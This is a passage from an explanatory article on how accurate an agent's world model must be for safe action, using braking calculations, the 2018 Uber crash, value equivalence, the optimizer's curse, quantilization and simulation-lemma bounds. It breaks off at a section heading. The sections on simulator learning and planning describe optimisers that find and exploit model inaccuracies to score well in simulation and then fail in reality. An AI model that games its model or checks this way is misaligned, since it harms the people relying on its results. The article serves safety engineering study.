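# How precise an agent's world model must be before it can act safely

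## World models, model error and safety

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a thermostat, a warehouse robot, a driverless car or a program that edits files. Many agents predict what each available action would lead to and take the one with the best predicted result. An agent's world model is whatever it uses to make these predictions. No world model of a real environment is exact, and an agent that acts on a wrong prediction can cause harm that a better prediction would have prevented. Engineers have long had to ask how wrong a model can be before it causes such harm. The question has become harder to answer now that many agents learn their models from data.

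A world model can be very small. The formula for a car's stopping distance is one, since it predicts where the car will stop if it brakes now. A neural network that generates video of the next few seconds of traffic is another. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models for robots and vehicles, defines a world model as a model that uses the agent's past observations and actions, and a candidate sequence of actions, to predict how the parts of the environment that matter for the task will develop. According to the survey, a model is valuable because it improves behaviour, and many models used for planning never generate an image.

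The model predicts from a state, which is a description of the situation. *Agent Design Space*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, defines states as the different ways the world could be, but its thermostat example shows how much a useful description can leave out. The room is cold, comfortable or hot, and the thermostat is off or heating, which gives six states. They omit nearly everything about the room but are enough for deciding when to heat it.

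A policy is a rule that determines an agent's actions from its observations, whereas a world model makes predictions. A thermostat needs only a policy, such as "heat while the room is cold." Other agents use a world model only during training. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how such models fail, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy trained on simulated experience can keep the model's biases after deployment, when the agent no longer uses the model.

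The horizon is the number of steps over which an agent plans, or over which a guarantee must hold. A greedy agent looks one step ahead, while a legged robot's balance controller has no last step because it must continually keep the robot from falling. Feedback means choosing each action after observing the results of the previous ones. A robot without feedback navigates by dead reckoning, which means it starts from a known position and calculates every later one from its own movements. If a wheel slips, or its diameter differs slightly from the one in the model, the errors accumulate until the estimated position is useless, as Poole and Mackworth explain in *Acting with Reasoning*, another section of the textbook. A robot that also observes its surroundings can correct the estimate as it moves.

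### A car that brakes less well than its model predicts

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure danger in traffic, gives a car's minimum stopping distance as *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* is its constant deceleration. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its software uses a deceleration of 8 m/s² to predict when it will stop. The software calculates a stopping distance of 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m, so the car starts braking 25 m from the obstacle. But the road is wet, and the car can decelerate at only 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

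At 10 m/s, the same model with the same error predicts 6.25 m when the car needs 10 m, a shortfall of 3.75 m. The formula squares speed, so halving the speed divides the shortfall by four.

Errors of this size are realistic. Müller and Müller's *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests* evaluated 2,080 emergency-braking measurements from roads in and around Berlin. The maximum coefficient of friction ranged from 0.5 to 1.05 across dry, moist and wet surfaces, or a deceleration of roughly 5 to 10 m/s². On dry asphalt alone it ranged from 0.66 to 1.05, partly because the route included several kinds of asphalt. A car whose world model identifies the surface only as dry asphalt might therefore need between 19 and 31 m to stop from 20 m/s.

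Stopping distances vary more in winter. The calculator in *Stopping Distance*, from the Finnish road safety organisation Liikenneturva, assumes a deceleration of 3 m/s² on snow and 1.5 m/s² on ice, which would give stopping distances of 67 m and 133 m. It also allows one second for the driver to react, which at 20 m/s adds 20 m however good the brakes are. The example here omits reaction time so that braking power is the model's only error.

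### Wrong numbers, randomness and missing pieces

The car crashed because of one wrong number, but a prediction can fail in other ways. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several sources of uncertainty in systems that change over time: imperfect sensors, which leave the current state uncertain; wrong parameters; randomness; and structural error.

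A parameter is a number in the model that a person or a learning procedure has to estimate, like the deceleration of 8 m/s². An error in a parameter is systematic because the same wrong value enters every prediction. More data will reduce the error. After measuring a few stops on the wet road, the car's software could replace the 8 with something close to 5.

If the car repeats the stop from the same speed on the same road, the distance will vary randomly by a little, since the tyres never meet exactly the same patch of surface twice. Further measurements do not shrink that variation, but they help establish how wide it is. An error in the estimated spread matters for safety because it also distorts the estimated probability of rare events, such as an unusually long stop.

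Sale and colleagues list four forms of structural error, which is error in what the model contains. The model may use the wrong kind of equation, such as a straight line for a curved relationship. It may lack a variable, such as road wetness in a braking model that uses one constant for all roads. It may have the wrong type of dynamics, treating a delayed effect as immediate or a random process as fixed. Or it may misdescribe what the sensors measure.

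Collecting more data is a poor remedy here. Fitting a model to data finds the best numbers for its existing equations, and its uncertainty estimates cover only the possibilities it can represent. Sale and colleagues write that the question of which model is right "cannot be answered from inside any single model". According to *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020), a paper on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards), only a model with more capacity can cure this kind of inadequacy. A larger model helps only if the data contain the missing pattern, so it will not help if no sensor recorded the road surface.

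A fatal crash in Arizona shows how an omission from a world model can make an agent unsafe. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. US crash investigators found that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019). The radar first detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact. In that time a car at 20 m/s covers 112 m, nearly three times the distance it needs to stop even when braking at only 5 m/s². The software classified her first as a vehicle and then as several other things, and it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path, an error that a more accurate braking figure would not have corrected.

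Whether an error counts as chance depends on the model. If a car's model has no variable for wetness, the difference between its stopping distances on wet and dry roads counts as chance. With a rain sensor and a separate braking figure for wet roads, the car can predict most of that difference.

### Safety and performance

Whether an error matters depends on what the agent is supposed to achieve. In reinforcement learning, performance usually means expected cumulative reward, which is the total reward along the way, averaged over the situations in which the agent might start. Safety takes a different mathematical form. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the agent maximises reward subject to a safety condition on the states it passes through. Poole and Mackworth similarly distinguish achievement goals, which must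 be true at the end, from maintenance goals, which must be true throughout. Their robot has to deliver a coffee and a banana, and must not make a mess or hurt anyone on the way.

A safety constraint is a set of states that the agent must not enter, or may enter only with a stated small probability. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) notes that a state can be safe now and still lead to a violation later, because the agent's means of acting are limited. At 20 m/s and 20 m from the obstacle, the car has not hit anything, but it would have to brake at 10 m/s² to stop in time, and if it cannot steer around the obstacle, the crash is already certain. The agent needs its world model to recognise such states in advance and avoid them.

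A world model can be adequate for predicting reward but not for acting safely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain this in terms of what the agent's internal state preserves. Two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable the agent needs to choose a safe action. For example, a delivery van that brakes gently all day will arrive on time whether the roads are wet or dry. Training a model to predict its arrival times therefore does little to make the model track the road surface, which matters when the van has to stop hard.

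In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested Vista and GEM, two models that generate video of the road ahead from a camera image and a planned path. They took 100 scenes from dashcam recordings of real accidents and started each model half a second before the crash. The generated video contained a collision in 9 scenes with Vista and 12 with GEM. In the others, the approaching vehicle might vanish or speed away, or the camera car might stop even though its planned path continued. The researchers attribute this to training on routine driving datasets, which contain hardly any collisions, so nearly every dangerous moment in them ends safely.

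Researchers moved a pedestrian dummy across the path of a van on a controlled route, and afterwards used the world model Vista to choose between driving on and braking at recorded moments from six trials. The choice was right every time before the dummy set off, but 30% of the time once it was crossing. The team's own model, trained on videos of both crashes and routine driving, scored 90% before the crossing and 100% during it.

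If one decision in a thousand on ordinary roads involved somebody stepping out, and these rates carried over, Vista would choose correctly 99.93% of the time and the other model about 90%. A ranking by average accuracy would therefore favour Vista, even though it fails seven times in ten when there is a person in the road. The real difference in routine driving is probably much smaller, since all three of the second model's mistakes were braking slightly early, just before the dummy moved. The test was also small, with 30 decisions in each stage, and the van drove slowly. Even so, Vista's fall from 100% to 30% is hard to attribute to chance, and nobody looking only at the routine decisions would have expected it.

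Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that safety assurance requires more than predicting what is likely to happen. It must also cover what could happen when sensors degrade or an assumption fails, and the assumptions and limits behind a safety claim are often not part of the model.

### How accurate the braking figure has to be

The braking example is more useful if we fix the speed *v* and the free distance *d* and calculate the lowest true deceleration that still avoids the obstacle, rather than the stopping distance. This deceleration is *v*²/(2*d*), which the table compares with the model's figure of 8 m/s².

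| Speed | Free distance | Lowest safe braking power | How far the true figure may fall below 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 20 m | 10 m/s² | Unsafe even if the model is exact |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 8 m/s² | 0 |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 6.7 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² (17%) |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 5 m/s² | 3 m/s² (38%) |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² (50%) |
| 10 m/s | 25 m | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² (75%) |

The model is the same in every row. With 25 m free, it has to be exactly right at 20 m/s, but at 10 m/s it could overstate the braking power by a factor of four without causing a crash.

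Traffic engineers measure this with the Brake Threat Number, which divides the braking a car needs by the braking it has available. At 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. With 30 m free at 20 m/s, the car needs to brake at 6.7 m/s². Its software assumes 8 m/s² is available, so it would calculate 0.83 and carry on. The true value is 1.33 because the wet road allows only 5 m/s².

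The tolerance also depends on the constraint. If the car must stop at least 5 m short of the obstacle, 30 m of road leaves only 25 m for braking, and a tolerance of 1.3 m/s² shrinks to zero. The direction of the error matters too. When a car starts braking 25 m away and the model's braking figure is off by 2 m/s², the car stops with 5 m to spare if it actually brakes at 10 m/s², but needs 33 m and crashes if it brakes at 6 m/s². If the car instead steers into an empty lane without braking, the braking figure is irrelevant.

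A world model's accuracy can be usefully judged only for a stated action, constraint and margin for error. More generally, Poole and Mackworth note in their textbook that there is usually no best model of the world independent of what the agent will do with it.

Most plans have a longer horizon than a single stop on a single road, so errors can build up. A car that measures its deceleration while braking has feedback, but how much this helps depends on how much road remains when the correction takes effect. Its designers can also leave more room for error by having it drive more slowly or brake earlier, which somewhat reduces performance. The strength of the planner matters too, because a search through thousands of possible actions may well settle on one that looks safe only because the model is wrong about it. The precision an agent needs depends on all of these factors, as well as the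 size and direction of the error and the probability of harm that people are prepared to accept.

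## Which errors matter, and why planning seeks them out

Engineers usually score a learned world model by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes and averaging the errors. The average can hide failures in rare situations, as it would have for the video model Vista and the pedestrian dummy. It also covers only the situations in the recording, whereas a planning agent chooses which situations to enter. Suppose a model scores 99.99% because it predicts correctly except in one kind of situation, which makes up 1 in 10,000 steps of the test data. If the error makes that situation look attractive and the agent spends a tenth of its time there, a tenth of the predictions it relies on are wrong, which is a thousand times the measured error rate.

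### Closeness with and without feedback

Two comparisons from control engineering show that a model can fit the data well and still predict poorly what happens once an agent starts reacting to what it observes. In the first, a motor receives a constant signal of 1, and its output climbs towards 100, covering about 63% of the distance in the first second. A second motor is identical except for two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each, such as a filter or a slow valve might add. The same signal produces almost the same curve in both motors, so a model that left out the lags would appear very accurate.

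Each motor now gets a controller that continually sets the signal equal to the difference between the target and the current output. The motor without lags settles at 99% of its target within a few hundredths of a second. In the motor with lags, each correction takes effect after the output has passed the target, and is strong enough to send it further past on the other side. The output swings about seven times a second, and the swings double in size roughly every half second. The lags are harmful because the controller reacts so strongly. At less than about 84% of its strength, it would keep both motors stable.

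Two systems can also behave very differently on their own but almost identically under control. Under a constant signal of 1, the output of the motor without lags reaches about 86 after two seconds, while that of an unstable process, such as a chemical reaction that speeds up as it heats, passes 600 and keeps accelerating. With the controller attached, the motor settles at 99% of the target and the unstable process at 101%, equally fast. An engineer who used the motor as a model of the reaction would be completely wrong about the reaction's long-run behaviour without control, but would still get a working controller, provided that the sensor never failed.

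The gap metric measures the distance between systems in a way that suits this use. It compares all the input-output pairs that each system allows, because in a feedback loop the input and output depend on each other. For a device that multiplies its input by a constant, these pairs form a straight line through the origin, and the gap between two devices is the sine of the angle between their lines. The gap is 0 for identical devices and never exceeds 1. Devices that multiply by 100 and by 200 both have nearly vertical lines, so the gap between them is only 0.005, although one output is twice the other. Devices that multiply by 1 and by −1 have perpendicular lines and a gap of 1, and a controller that corrects errors in one would push the other the wrong way.

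For systems that change over time, Glenn Vinnicombe's later version of the metric checks that the two systems are of comparable types, then makes this comparison at every frequency of oscillation and takes the largest result. By this measure, the motors with and without lags are 0.98 apart, close to the maximum, while the motor and the unstable process are 0.02 apart. Vinnicombe recommended keeping the distance between a model and the real system below about a third.

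The distance also gives a tolerance for model error. Each combination of a model and a controller has a stability margin, and the controller is guaranteed to stabilise any real system closer to the model than that margin. For the motor without lags and the controller described above, the margin is 0.71. The unstable process is well within this margin, but the motor with lags is outside it. A system outside the margin is not necessarily unstable, but the controller is no longer guaranteed to stabilise it.

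The metric concerns the stability of linear systems, whose response is proportional to their input. A car's brake controller can be stable and still stop the car a metre too late. For a safety constraint such as a maximum stopping distance, an engineer has to measure the error in the quantity that the constraint limits.

### Predicting only what affects the reward

The idea that a model should be accurate only where its use requires it also appears in reinforcement learning. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that because an agent's model has limited capacity, the agent should use that capacity for whatever helps it choose actions.

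Their definition relies on value, which is the total reward an agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy, with later rewards counting for less. Many agents calculate values by repeating one update:

new value of a state = expected immediate reward + *γ* × average value of the next state

The discount factor *γ* is a number below 1. The world model supplies the immediate reward and the probabilities of the next states. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this update gives the same result with either model for every policy and function in those sets. A value function here can be any rule that assigns a number to each state.

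For example, suppose a delivery company rewards its van's software with 10 for an early arrival, 5 for an on-time arrival and 0 for no arrival. On one route, the van arrives early 1% of the time, arrives on time 98% of the time and crashes the remaining 1%. The average reward is 0.1 + 4.9 + 0 = 5. A model that predicts an on-time arrival with certainty also gives 5, so it is value equivalent to the truth for this reward even though it never predicts a crash.

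Adding requirements shrinks the set of acceptable models. Suppose the model must also give the right average for a function that equals 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise. It must now predict a crash probability of 1%, and since the average reward must still be 5, the other two probabilities can only be 1% and 98%. The simpler model no longer qualifies. Grimm and colleagues prove in general that as designers add policies and functions, the set of equivalent models shrinks until only a perfect model remains, if the agent can represent one. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a full description of the dynamics has 39,600 free numbers. Matching ten independent functions under every policy leaves at most 36,000, and matching a hundred leaves none.

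Fitting a model to predict the next state as well as possible means compromising across all policies and functions. The paper shows that such a fit can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. In its experiments, agents learned from random actions in small tasks, including finding a way through four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart, using models with too little capacity to represent everything. Models fitted for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models fitted for prediction, especially when capacity was tightest. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a later paper on the same principle, also notes that conventional model learning may devote effort to irrelevant parts of the environment. DeepMind's MuZero, the best-known system of the value-equivalent type, learned to play board games and Atari games by predicting rewards, values and promising moves,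 without reconstructing what the screen or board would look like.

The van example is another case of a model that predicts reward well but is inadequate for safety. According to the safety survey by Wang and colleagues, rewards, tasks and search targets largely determine what information such a model keeps. Designers can reduce the risk by adding the safety constraint, such as the van's crash function, to the list of functions the model must get right. This protects against the harms they list, but the model could still lose the information needed to foresee a harm nobody thought of, and testing it on the listed functions would not reveal the loss.

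Value equivalence also depends on which policies are considered. A model that is value equivalent for gentle driving may be wrong about emergency stops. If engineers then attach a stronger planner that considers manoeuvres outside the original set, the earlier equivalence does not guarantee that the model will evaluate those manoeuvres correctly.

### When better prediction leads to a worse choice

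In 2020 Nathan Lambert and colleagues coined the term "objective mismatch" for training a model to predict the next state and then using it to earn reward. They tested agents that planned with learned neural networks, using simulations of a running robot and a cart balancing a pole. How well a model predicted was often a poor guide to how much reward the agent earned with it. They also deliberately altered a model of the cart so that it predicted about as well as before but the agent using it performed much worse. Grimm and colleagues credit earlier researchers with observing that minimising prediction error is not the same as maximising performance. The 2020 experiments used small tasks and methods that are now old, but the reasoning applies to models of any size.

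*More accurate models can be worse*, an online essay, supports its title with two examples that don't involve machine learning. In the first, somebody swaps a hungry tourist's map of restaurants and sights for a long book that lists who lives at each address. The book contains far more correct information about the city, but it is useless for finding lunch. The second example shows that a more accurate source can be worse even on average, over all the things a person could want. A prisoner in a locked room must enter the right password or die, and trades a book that happens to contain the password for a library about the room's machinery. The library contains more information but is worse for almost every goal, because almost every goal requires getting out alive.

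A commenter objected, in line with Poole and Mackworth's point, that no model is the most accurate in the abstract, and that the obvious approach is to test a model on the questions the agent asks while deciding. The essay's author replied that developers measure accuracy on samples of data, which may not resemble those questions. The commenter is right about what accuracy should mean, although developers do commonly measure it the way the author describes. A developer who knew the agent's questions in advance could test the model on them, but in a large environment the questions depend on which plans the agent will consider.

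Another commenter described a case from database software, in which a program estimates how long each of many ways to run a query would take and picks the fastest. When it chooses badly, engineers usually give it more detailed statistics about the data, and occasionally this leads to a worse choice. Suppose plan A really takes 100 seconds and plan B 120 seconds, but the program estimates 50 and 60. It correctly picks A. New statistics then raise the estimate for A to the correct 100 and leave the estimate for B at 60. The total error has fallen from 110 seconds to 60, but the program switches to the slower plan. The original errors were large but similar enough to keep the plans in the right order, and correcting only one of them reversed that order.

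A model with no error in any of the options would have led to the right plan, so accuracy is not harmful in itself. The difficulty arises when a model becomes more accurate about some options but not others.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A planner that compares many options tends to pick one whose value the model overestimates, even if the model has no bias towards optimism. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It arises because a high estimate can come from a good option or from an upward error, and choosing the highest estimate selects for both.

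Suppose a car's software compares several manoeuvres and picks the one with the largest predicted distance to an obstacle. Each manoeuvre would really leave 2 m, but the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m. If there is only one manoeuvre to consider, its prediction is right on average. With ten, the largest error averages 1.54 m, so the chosen manoeuvre has an average predicted clearance of 3.54 m but an actual clearance of 2 m.

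Model errors are more worrying for safety when the software tries to go as fast as it can while still stopping in time. Suppose it considers a number of fast manoeuvres that would all overshoot the limit by 2 m. With the same errors as before, the model has a 2.3% chance of wrongly predicting that a given one is safe, and one such mistake is enough for the software to choose an unsafe manoeuvre.

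| Manoeuvres compared | Average overestimate for the best-looking one | Chance that at least one unsafe manoeuvre looks safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.56 m | 4% |
| 10 | 1.54 m | 21% |
| 100 | 2.51 m | 90% |

The model is equally accurate in every row. A safety test of its predictions on randomly chosen manoeuvres would find dangerous mistakes in 2% of them, but a planner searching through a hundred fast manoeuvres would nearly always find at least one such mistake.

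Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If the true clearances of different manoeuvres vary as much as the model's errors do, the software should halve the difference between each estimate and the overall average. The adjusted estimate for the chosen manoeuvre is then right on average, if the software has the right figures for both kinds of variation. When all the estimates are equally uncertain, the adjustment leaves their order unchanged, so the software picks the same manoeuvre but no longer overstates its clearance. That matters if it has to decide whether even the best manoeuvre is safe enough. The adjustment moves less certain estimates further, so when some are less certain than others, it can change which manoeuvre comes first.

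The effect is large when the errors are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.9, the average overestimate from ten manoeuvres falls from 1.54 m to 0.49 m. A single wrong braking figure is an extreme case, because it can shift every prediction in the same direction. Selection then adds little error, but every manoeuvre still has the shared error, so picking another one will not help. The effect also shrinks when some options are clearly better than others. With two manoeuvres whose true clearances differ by 2 m, the average overestimate is 0.21 m, compared with 0.56 m when the clearances are equal.

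### Fitting a model to the policies that will use it

The same selection happens when an agent trains inside a learned simulator, but the agent may try millions of variations. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue that a reinforcement-learning algorithm will inevitably find and exploit small inaccuracies in the simulator. The resulting policies can perform very well in simulation but fail in reality.

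One proposal is to choose the simulator with the smallest worst-case error. A simulator's error on a policy is the difference between the policy's value in the real environment and the value the simulator predicts, and its worst-case error is the largest such difference over all policies of interest. Learning then becomes a game in which one player looks for the policy that exposes the greatest error and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce it.

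This target lies between a stricter and a looser one. Under the stricter target, the simulator would have to reproduce every sequence of events, including the static on a background television, even if nothing the agent wants depends on it. Under the looser target, the simulator would have to give the right value only for the best policy, which would be of little use. In a choice among slot machines, it could be right about the best machine and arbitrarily wrong about the rest, so if the best machine changed slightly, the agent would have no way to tell which to try instead.

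Searching all policies for the worst one is impractical, so Dann and colleagues turn the search into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. At each step, the agent receives a reward equal to the simulator's prediction error, so it learns to go where the simulator is most wrong. For every policy, the difference in value is at most the highest total reward the agent can achieve, multiplied by *γ* and by a constant for how sharply predicted value changes between neighbouring states. Researchers can then collect real data where the agent finds large errors, retrain the simulator and repeat.

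The new data matter because the guarantees depend on coverage. The guarantees multiply the model's average error on the training data by a factor: the largest ratio between how often any policy of interest visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the data. If an agent spends a tenth of its time in a situation that makes up 1 in 10,000 training steps, the factor is at least 1,000. A guarantee with a factor that large permits almost any error, so the researchers try to reduce the factor.

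In experiments on continuous control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained entirely in simulation performed close to the best possible level in the real task. This is some evidence that ordinary training leaves errors where a planner can find them, though the reduction is modest. The method also poses a practical safety problem, because an agent that seeks out prediction errors has to act in the real environment to measure them. A car with a poor model of its brakes would have to provoke skids, so its developers would have to run the search on a test track. However, because the search looks for errors in the predicted next state regardless of the task's rewards, it can find mispredicted crashes even if crashes carry no penalty.

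"Inevitably" is probably too strong. Wang and colleagues write more cautiously that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically, and a 2026 test of safety margins found no extra exploitation by one planner. The calculations above suggest why results should differ. A planner exploits errors only if they vary between the plans it compares, some of those plans look better than they are, and its search is thorough enough to find those plans. A planner that compares a few similar manoeuvres may find nothing to exploit in a model that would badly mislead a stronger planner, so tests with a weak planner are poor evidence of how the same model will perform with a stronger one.

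### Limiting how hard the agent selects

Designers can penalize plans whose predictions are uncertain, but this works only if the agent can tell which predictions are uncertain. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, which limits how strongly the agent selects for predicted value. It requires a base distribution of actions that are acceptably safe on average, such as a record of what competent human drivers did in similar situations. The agent ranks these actions by predicted value, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to how common each was in the base distribution. With *q* = 1 the agent imitates the drivers, and as *q* approaches 0 it acts more like an ordinary planner, which always takes the action with the highest predicted value.

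The safety bound holds because keeping a fraction *q* of the distribution and rescaling it to add up to 100% makes any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. If harm is measured on a scale that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. For example, if 1 in 100,000 of the drivers' manoeuvres causes a crash, the agent's crash rate is at most 1 in 10,000 with *q* = 10% and at most 1 in 1,000 with *q* = 1%. The agent reaches these limits only if every dangerous manoeuvre ranks within the top fraction it keeps.

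This bound holds however inaccurate the world model is, even if its ranking is completely wrong or consistently favours the most dangerous actions. Taylor also proved that if one knows only the average harm under the base distribution, no other rule achieves a higher predicted value with the same worst-case limit.

Drawing at random from the top actions, instead of taking the best one, lowers performance. If the predicted values follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 actions scores on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, while an action drawn from the top 10% scores 1.75, so the agent gives up nearly half of the predicted gain. Some of that gain would have been illusory, since the highest scores are also the most likely to be overestimates, but if the model is good, the agent does lose actual value.

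Quantilization also shifts the need for precision from the world model to the base distribution. Somebody has to know that the drivers' actions are safe on average in the situations the agent will meet, and a rate as low as 1 in 100,000 is hard to measure. An action's harm must also stay the same when an agent chooses it more often. A short cut through a residential street may be harmless when a few drivers take it and dangerous when a whole fleet does.

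The bound covers one choice, so if the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately, the factor can multiply with each step. With *q* = 10%, it can be 10 for one step, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. If the agent chooses among whole plans instead, the factor stays at 10, but the designers then need a base distribution of plans that are safe from beginning to end.

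## How errors add up over a long plan

An agent that plans several steps ahead must use its own predictions as inputs. The first prediction starts from a state the agent has observed, but the second starts from a predicted state that may already be wrong, and the model then adds a new error. Researchers call this compounding error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that a model can be accurate at each step and still fail over a long plan, and that no known remedy eliminates the problem.

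### The simulation lemma

In 2002 Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the simulation lemma, which turns a limit on a model's one-step errors into a limit on the error in a policy's predicted value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in this form:

value error ≤ ε_R / (1 − *γ*) + *γ* × ε_T / (2(1 − *γ*)²)

The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and *γ* is the discount factor, so the highest possible value is 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.99 this is 100, which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the total. The value error is the largest difference, across starting states, between the policy's real and predicted values. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for one step.

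ε_T measures errors in the predicted next state. For each state, one adds up the differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state, ignoring signs, and ε_T is the largest such total. Suppose a model gives three next states probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, when the true figures are 60%, 20% and 20%. The total is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. The model has put 10% of the probability in the wrong place, which is half of ε_T.

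The horizon is squared in the second term because a wrong transition has lasting effects. A wrong reward adds at most ε_R to the error at each of about 100 steps. After a wrong transition, the prediction continues from the wrong state, so every later reward may be wrong too. This can happen at any of about 100 steps, and each time it can affect up to 100 steps' worth of reward.

If the model predicts rewards perfectly and ε_T is 0.01, the lemma limits the value error to 49.5 out of a possible 100. If ε_T is 0.1, the limit is 495, which is useless because no value can be off by more than 100.

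### A tighter bound

The lemma gives such a large number because it counts some errors more than once. It adds ε_T/2 of misplaced probability at each step, even if earlier steps have already misplaced all of it. With ε_T = 0.1, each step adds 5%, so the total reaches 200% after 40 steps, although the model can misplace at most 100%.

Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking how much probability the true and predicted distributions share. They define the overlap of two distributions as the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. In the example with three next states, the overlap is 60% + 20% + 10% = 90%. After one step, it is at least 1 − ε_T/2. Where the distributions overlap, the real process and the model continue from the same state, so at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap remains after the next step. After *t* steps, the overlap is therefore at least (1 − ε_T/2)^*t*,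 which can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative.

Within the overlap, the true and predicted rewards differ by at most ε_R, and elsewhere they differ by at most 1. The expected rewards at step *t* therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_T/2)^*t*. Discounting these differences and adding them up over all steps gives:

value error ≤ 1/(1 − *γ*) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − *γ*(1 − ε_T/2))

With *γ* = 0.99 and perfect reward predictions, this is 33.1 for ε_T = 0.01 and 83.2 for ε_T = 0.1.

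No smaller bound can follow from the same information, because Lobel and Parr found an example that reaches this one. In the real environment, an agent stays in a good state forever and earns 1 at every step, for a value of 100. The model predicts a reward of 1 − ε_R in that state and a chance of ε_T/2 at each step of falling permanently into a second state, where the reward is 0. With ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.01, that chance is 0.5% per step and the predicted value is 66.9, so the error is 33.1. The example also works with the two systems swapped, which is worse for safety because the model then predicts that the agent will stay in the good state forever, when in reality it has a 1 in 200 chance of irreversible failure at every step.

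Both bounds apply to a fixed policy. If the agent uses the model to choose its policy, its loss can be up to twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue another. Suppose the model's values can be off by 10, the best policy is really worth 80, and another is really worth 60. The model may value both at 70, so the agent may pick the second and lose 20. For ε_T = 0.01, the agent can therefore lose at most 66 out of 100 by optimising in the wrong model.

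### From lost reward to the probability of failure

The same reasoning applies to a safety constraint if we treat failure as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. The probability of being in that state after *t* steps is then the probability of having failed by step *t*. Since the true and predicted distributions overlap by at least (1 − ε_T/2)^*t*, the predicted failure probability is off by at most 1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^*t*. Researchers who verify probabilistic systems use the same kind of bound. Bian and Abate (2017) proved a tight version for event sequences of limited length in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*. In *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) consider the bound unsuitable for long horizons.

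| Steps | Largest error in the failure probability if ε_T = 0.01 | ε_T that keeps this error to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.002 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.00002 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.000002 |

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes. To keep its predicted failure probability within 0.001 of the true value over that time, its model can assign only about a millionth of the probability to the wrong outcomes at each step. Accuracy this high is hardly possible to confirm by testing. To be 95% confident that an action in one state fails less than once in a million attempts, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure, and they would have to repeat this for every other state and action.

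However, few real systems are as bad as the two-state example, in which the model is wrong at every step, every error concerns failure, and the agent can never recover. ε_T also counts harmless errors, such as a wrong prediction about which of two empty lanes another car will choose. If the model is exact except in one situation, which the agent meets at most 10 times in 1,000 steps, ε_T in that situation can be as high as 0.0002 instead of 0.000002.

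Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the largest error over all states and actions is also hard to measure. They give another version of the lemma that uses the average error on the training data, plus a term for how far the agent's policy departs from the one that collected the data. Developers can measure that average, but the bound still grows with the square of the horizon.

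The outlook for long plans is better if one fixes the number of episodes the agent learns from instead of the one-step error. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) scales rewards so that the total for an episode lies between 0 and 1, as a failure probability does. It proves that the number of episodes an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy then hardly depends on episode length. Longer episodes contain more observations of the same dynamics, so the one-step error falls as the horizon grows. If the environment has no randomness, 100 times as many episodes reduce the remaining loss by a factor of about 100, compared with 10 in the worst case. But the proofs assume that the true dynamics are among the models the agent can learn, which rules out structural error.

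### Errors that grow, cancel or die out

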